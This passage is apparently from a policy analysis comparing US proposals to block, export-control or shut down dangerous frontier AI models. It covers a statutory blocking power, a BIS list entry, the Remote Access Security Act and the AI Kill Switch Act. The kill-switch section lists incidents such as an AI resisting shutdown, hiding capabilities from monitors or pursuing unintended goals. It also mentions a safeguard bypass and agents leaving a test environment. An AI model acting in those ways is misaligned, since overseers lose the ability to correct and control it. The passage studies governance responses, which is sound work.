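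### Creating a statutory power to block unsafe models

Amodei published his essay on June 10, two days before Anthropic received its letter. He proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If the tests pointed to unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

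Executive Order 14409 bars mandatory licensing, so this power would have to come from Congress. Rozenshtein argued after the letter that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and define a process. Anthropic took the same position on the night of the letter, backing a blocking power exercised through a process "grounded in technical facts" (quoted in MeriTalk).

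The best reason for such a law is that it would address the danger directly. If a model gives anyone usable help with a biological weapon, the government could block it for everyone. The developer would know which test the model had failed, and a court would have a standard for judging the decision. Because the test would come before release, the law could also cover open weights. One Senate bill on mandatory evaluation, S. 2938, already includes the wording "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", according to Congress.wiki.

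Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A compute threshold partly answers this accusation, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for the tests. It would still favor established laboratories over a newcomer about to cross the threshold.

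A more serious worry is that officials could punish a company they dislike by blocking its models. Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four risks and add protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay does not specify the protections. The First Amendment safeguards that Vagle's argument suggests for open weights would also suit hosted models.

Congress has so far concentrated on transparency. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) summarizes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require developers, depending on their size, to adopt risk-management frameworks, publish descriptions of their models and carry out continuing assessments. As summarized, the bill would give the government more information about a dangerous model but no power to stop it.

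The bill could also weaken state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline on November 19 that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than federal law. No bill text had followed by the end of November.

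### Publishing a technical control for all developers

The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify which technical features of AI models concern it and then publish a control in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have a permanent place on the control list. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that gives the type of item, so software would come under 0D521. BIS used that entry for something similar in January 2020, when it added software that helps people train neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images.

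A temporary entry would be quicker than legislation and fairer than a letter to one developer. Every developer could compare its model with the same description before launch, and BIS could not apply the control to Anthropic while ignoring an equally capable model from OpenAI. A temporary control also suits AI models because capabilities that are unusual now may seem ordinary in a year.

It is difficult to find features that BIS can both publish and defend. Training compute, which the former entry 4E091 used, is a poor guide to hacking ability, and the NSA's test is classified. BIS could publish a threshold score on a public hacking benchmark, require developers to request a classification for any model that exceeds it, and keep the decisive test secret. Developers would then know when they must request a classification, but they would not know the result in advance.

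A carelessly written list entry would also restrict the wrong people. Because it would cover the weights, it could require licenses for foreign engineers at every American laboratory, but it would probably not affect customers who only send prompts. BIS would need a broader statute to restrict those customers through the list.

### Extending export law to remote access

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683) would supply that statute by adding "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the Commerce Department control. The bill defines the term as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item subject to US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

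The House debate was mostly about chips. Representative Bill Huizenga argued that if China can't buy a technology, it "shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). But the bill's definition of remote access covers any item, including the weights of a hosted model. It also depends on the risk from using the item, so it fits prompting a model much better than the current definition of an export does.

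The bill would therefore probably have given the June letter the authority over hosted access that it seemed to lack. It amends section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA, which covers telling individual companies that they need a license, to include remote access. The bill adds no right to notice or appeal for a company that receives such a letter. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

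The bill covers remote access by foreign persons from any country, including Canadian civilians as well as Chinese military laboratories. Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supports the bill, told the House that remote access means access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text contains no such limit. BIS could write narrower rules, but the bill does not require it to.

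#### The case for it and the objections

Tan's main argument in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) is that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip while allowing its rental. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

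The November chip rule has since made this argument less urgent, because BIS can now restrict such rentals by requiring a license for the chips themselves. The bill would still add power over hosted models and chips inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. The power over domestic chips matters more now, since Chinese companies that lose access to data centers abroad may try to rent American ones.

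Enforcement would depend on providers knowing who their customers are. Tan notes that foreign companies can hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses and spread a training run across several data centers. The bill covers even "negligent" access, so a provider that skips checks would be taking a risk, though the bill does not lower the standard of proof for crimes.

Tan also expects China to retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths again, and foreign governments to object to US rules for data centers on their soil. US law lets American intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, so cutting off Chinese laboratories' access to those companies might reduce what the agencies learn about the laboratories. Once Washington has cut off access, it can no longer threaten to do so in negotiations.

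Tan proposes starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing customers that rent more than a certain amount of computing power. This is sensible for chips, because a frontier training run is so large that it is hard to miss. It would work badly for hosted models, where a dangerous answer may need only one prompt that uses little computing power.

A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on June 26, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would avoid most of the costs that Tan describes, but a provider that made money from a suspicious customer could choose not to report that customer.

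#### Status

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). A Senate version, S. 3519, also has support from both parties, with David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons as sponsors (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). In August the House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and this one will lapse too unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

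### Creating a separate emergency power

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft on Lieu's website dated ten days before the bill was introduced.

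A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Tarnbrook's large model, in the worked example, would need about 29,000 H100s for 120 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would be covered:

29,000 × 120 × 24 × $2 ≈ $167 million

At $1 per hour, the cost would be about $84 million, and the same model would not be covered. To be covered, a company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar means and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

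DHS could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
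- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate but could go as far as a full shutdown. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, and the order would stay in force while DHS did so. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that defied an order for 18 days, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, could owe $360 million.

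The case for the bill is that no federal law guarantees that a company can stop its own system, and that the government should have a clear emergency power. An order would apply to everyone who uses the model, so nobody would have to check users' nationality. The bill also lets the company challenge an order in court, which the June letter did not.

#### Gaps in the definitions

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable 5 episode, but the bill as drafted might not have covered either incident.

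The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a test. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

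In the Fable 5 case, researchers had found a bypass, but nobody had publicly reported a disaster or a model out of control. The bill requires that an incident has already occurred, so DHS could not act on the risk that someone might use the bypass later.

The revenue test is a bigger problem. Fable 5 launched in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt during its first calendar year, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use. DHS could try to fix this in the annual rules that update the bill's definitions, but Congress could do it more reliably by counting revenue from all of a company's models.

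The bill also mostly excludes open weights. A company that only posts the weights may not be offering a hosted service, and it could not shut down copies that other people run. DHS could act against a large company that hosts the model, if that company earns enough from it.

Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. At the end of November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee.

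### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Covers American misuse? | Known in advance? | Works without sorting users? | Covers open weights? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review plus letters | Review can; letters do not | No | Review does; letters do not | Reportedly not in review; letters only before publication | Barely, because ECRA limits lawsuits |
| Statutory power to block | Yes | The duty to test, but not the result | Yes | Yes, if publication counts as release | Yes, if Congress provides an appeal |
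| Published 0Y521 control | No | Yes, if BIS publishes a measurable limit | No | Only before publication | Barely, for the same reason as letters |
| Remote Access Security Act | No | Only if BIS writes a clear rule | No | No, but it could limit chips rented to run them | Barely, for the same reason as letters |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Partly, from cost and revenue | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, but the order applies meanwhile |

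The statutory power does best, partly because Congress could still write it to pass every test. An actual bill might do worse, as the AI Kill Switch Act did because of its revenue test.

The Remote Access Security Act does badly on these tests, though some of them are unfair to it. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent chips, and nationality is a reasonable basis for stopping them. But the bill's definition also covers hosted models and every foreign person. If Congress passed the bill alone, the next letter to a model developer would be harder to challenge and no better explained. Congress could avoid that by limiting the bill to computing power or to named countries, and dealing with dangerous models through a law that applies to all users.

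Neither these two bills nor Amodei's essay settles what happens when a model passes safety review and export officials then object to the same risk. A statute could bar BIS from sending a letter about a risk that reviewers had already assessed, unless it had new evidence and showed that evidence to the developer. Under that rule, BIS could still have acted on Amazon's report in June because the bypass was new, but Anthropic would have received the evidence in writing with the order.
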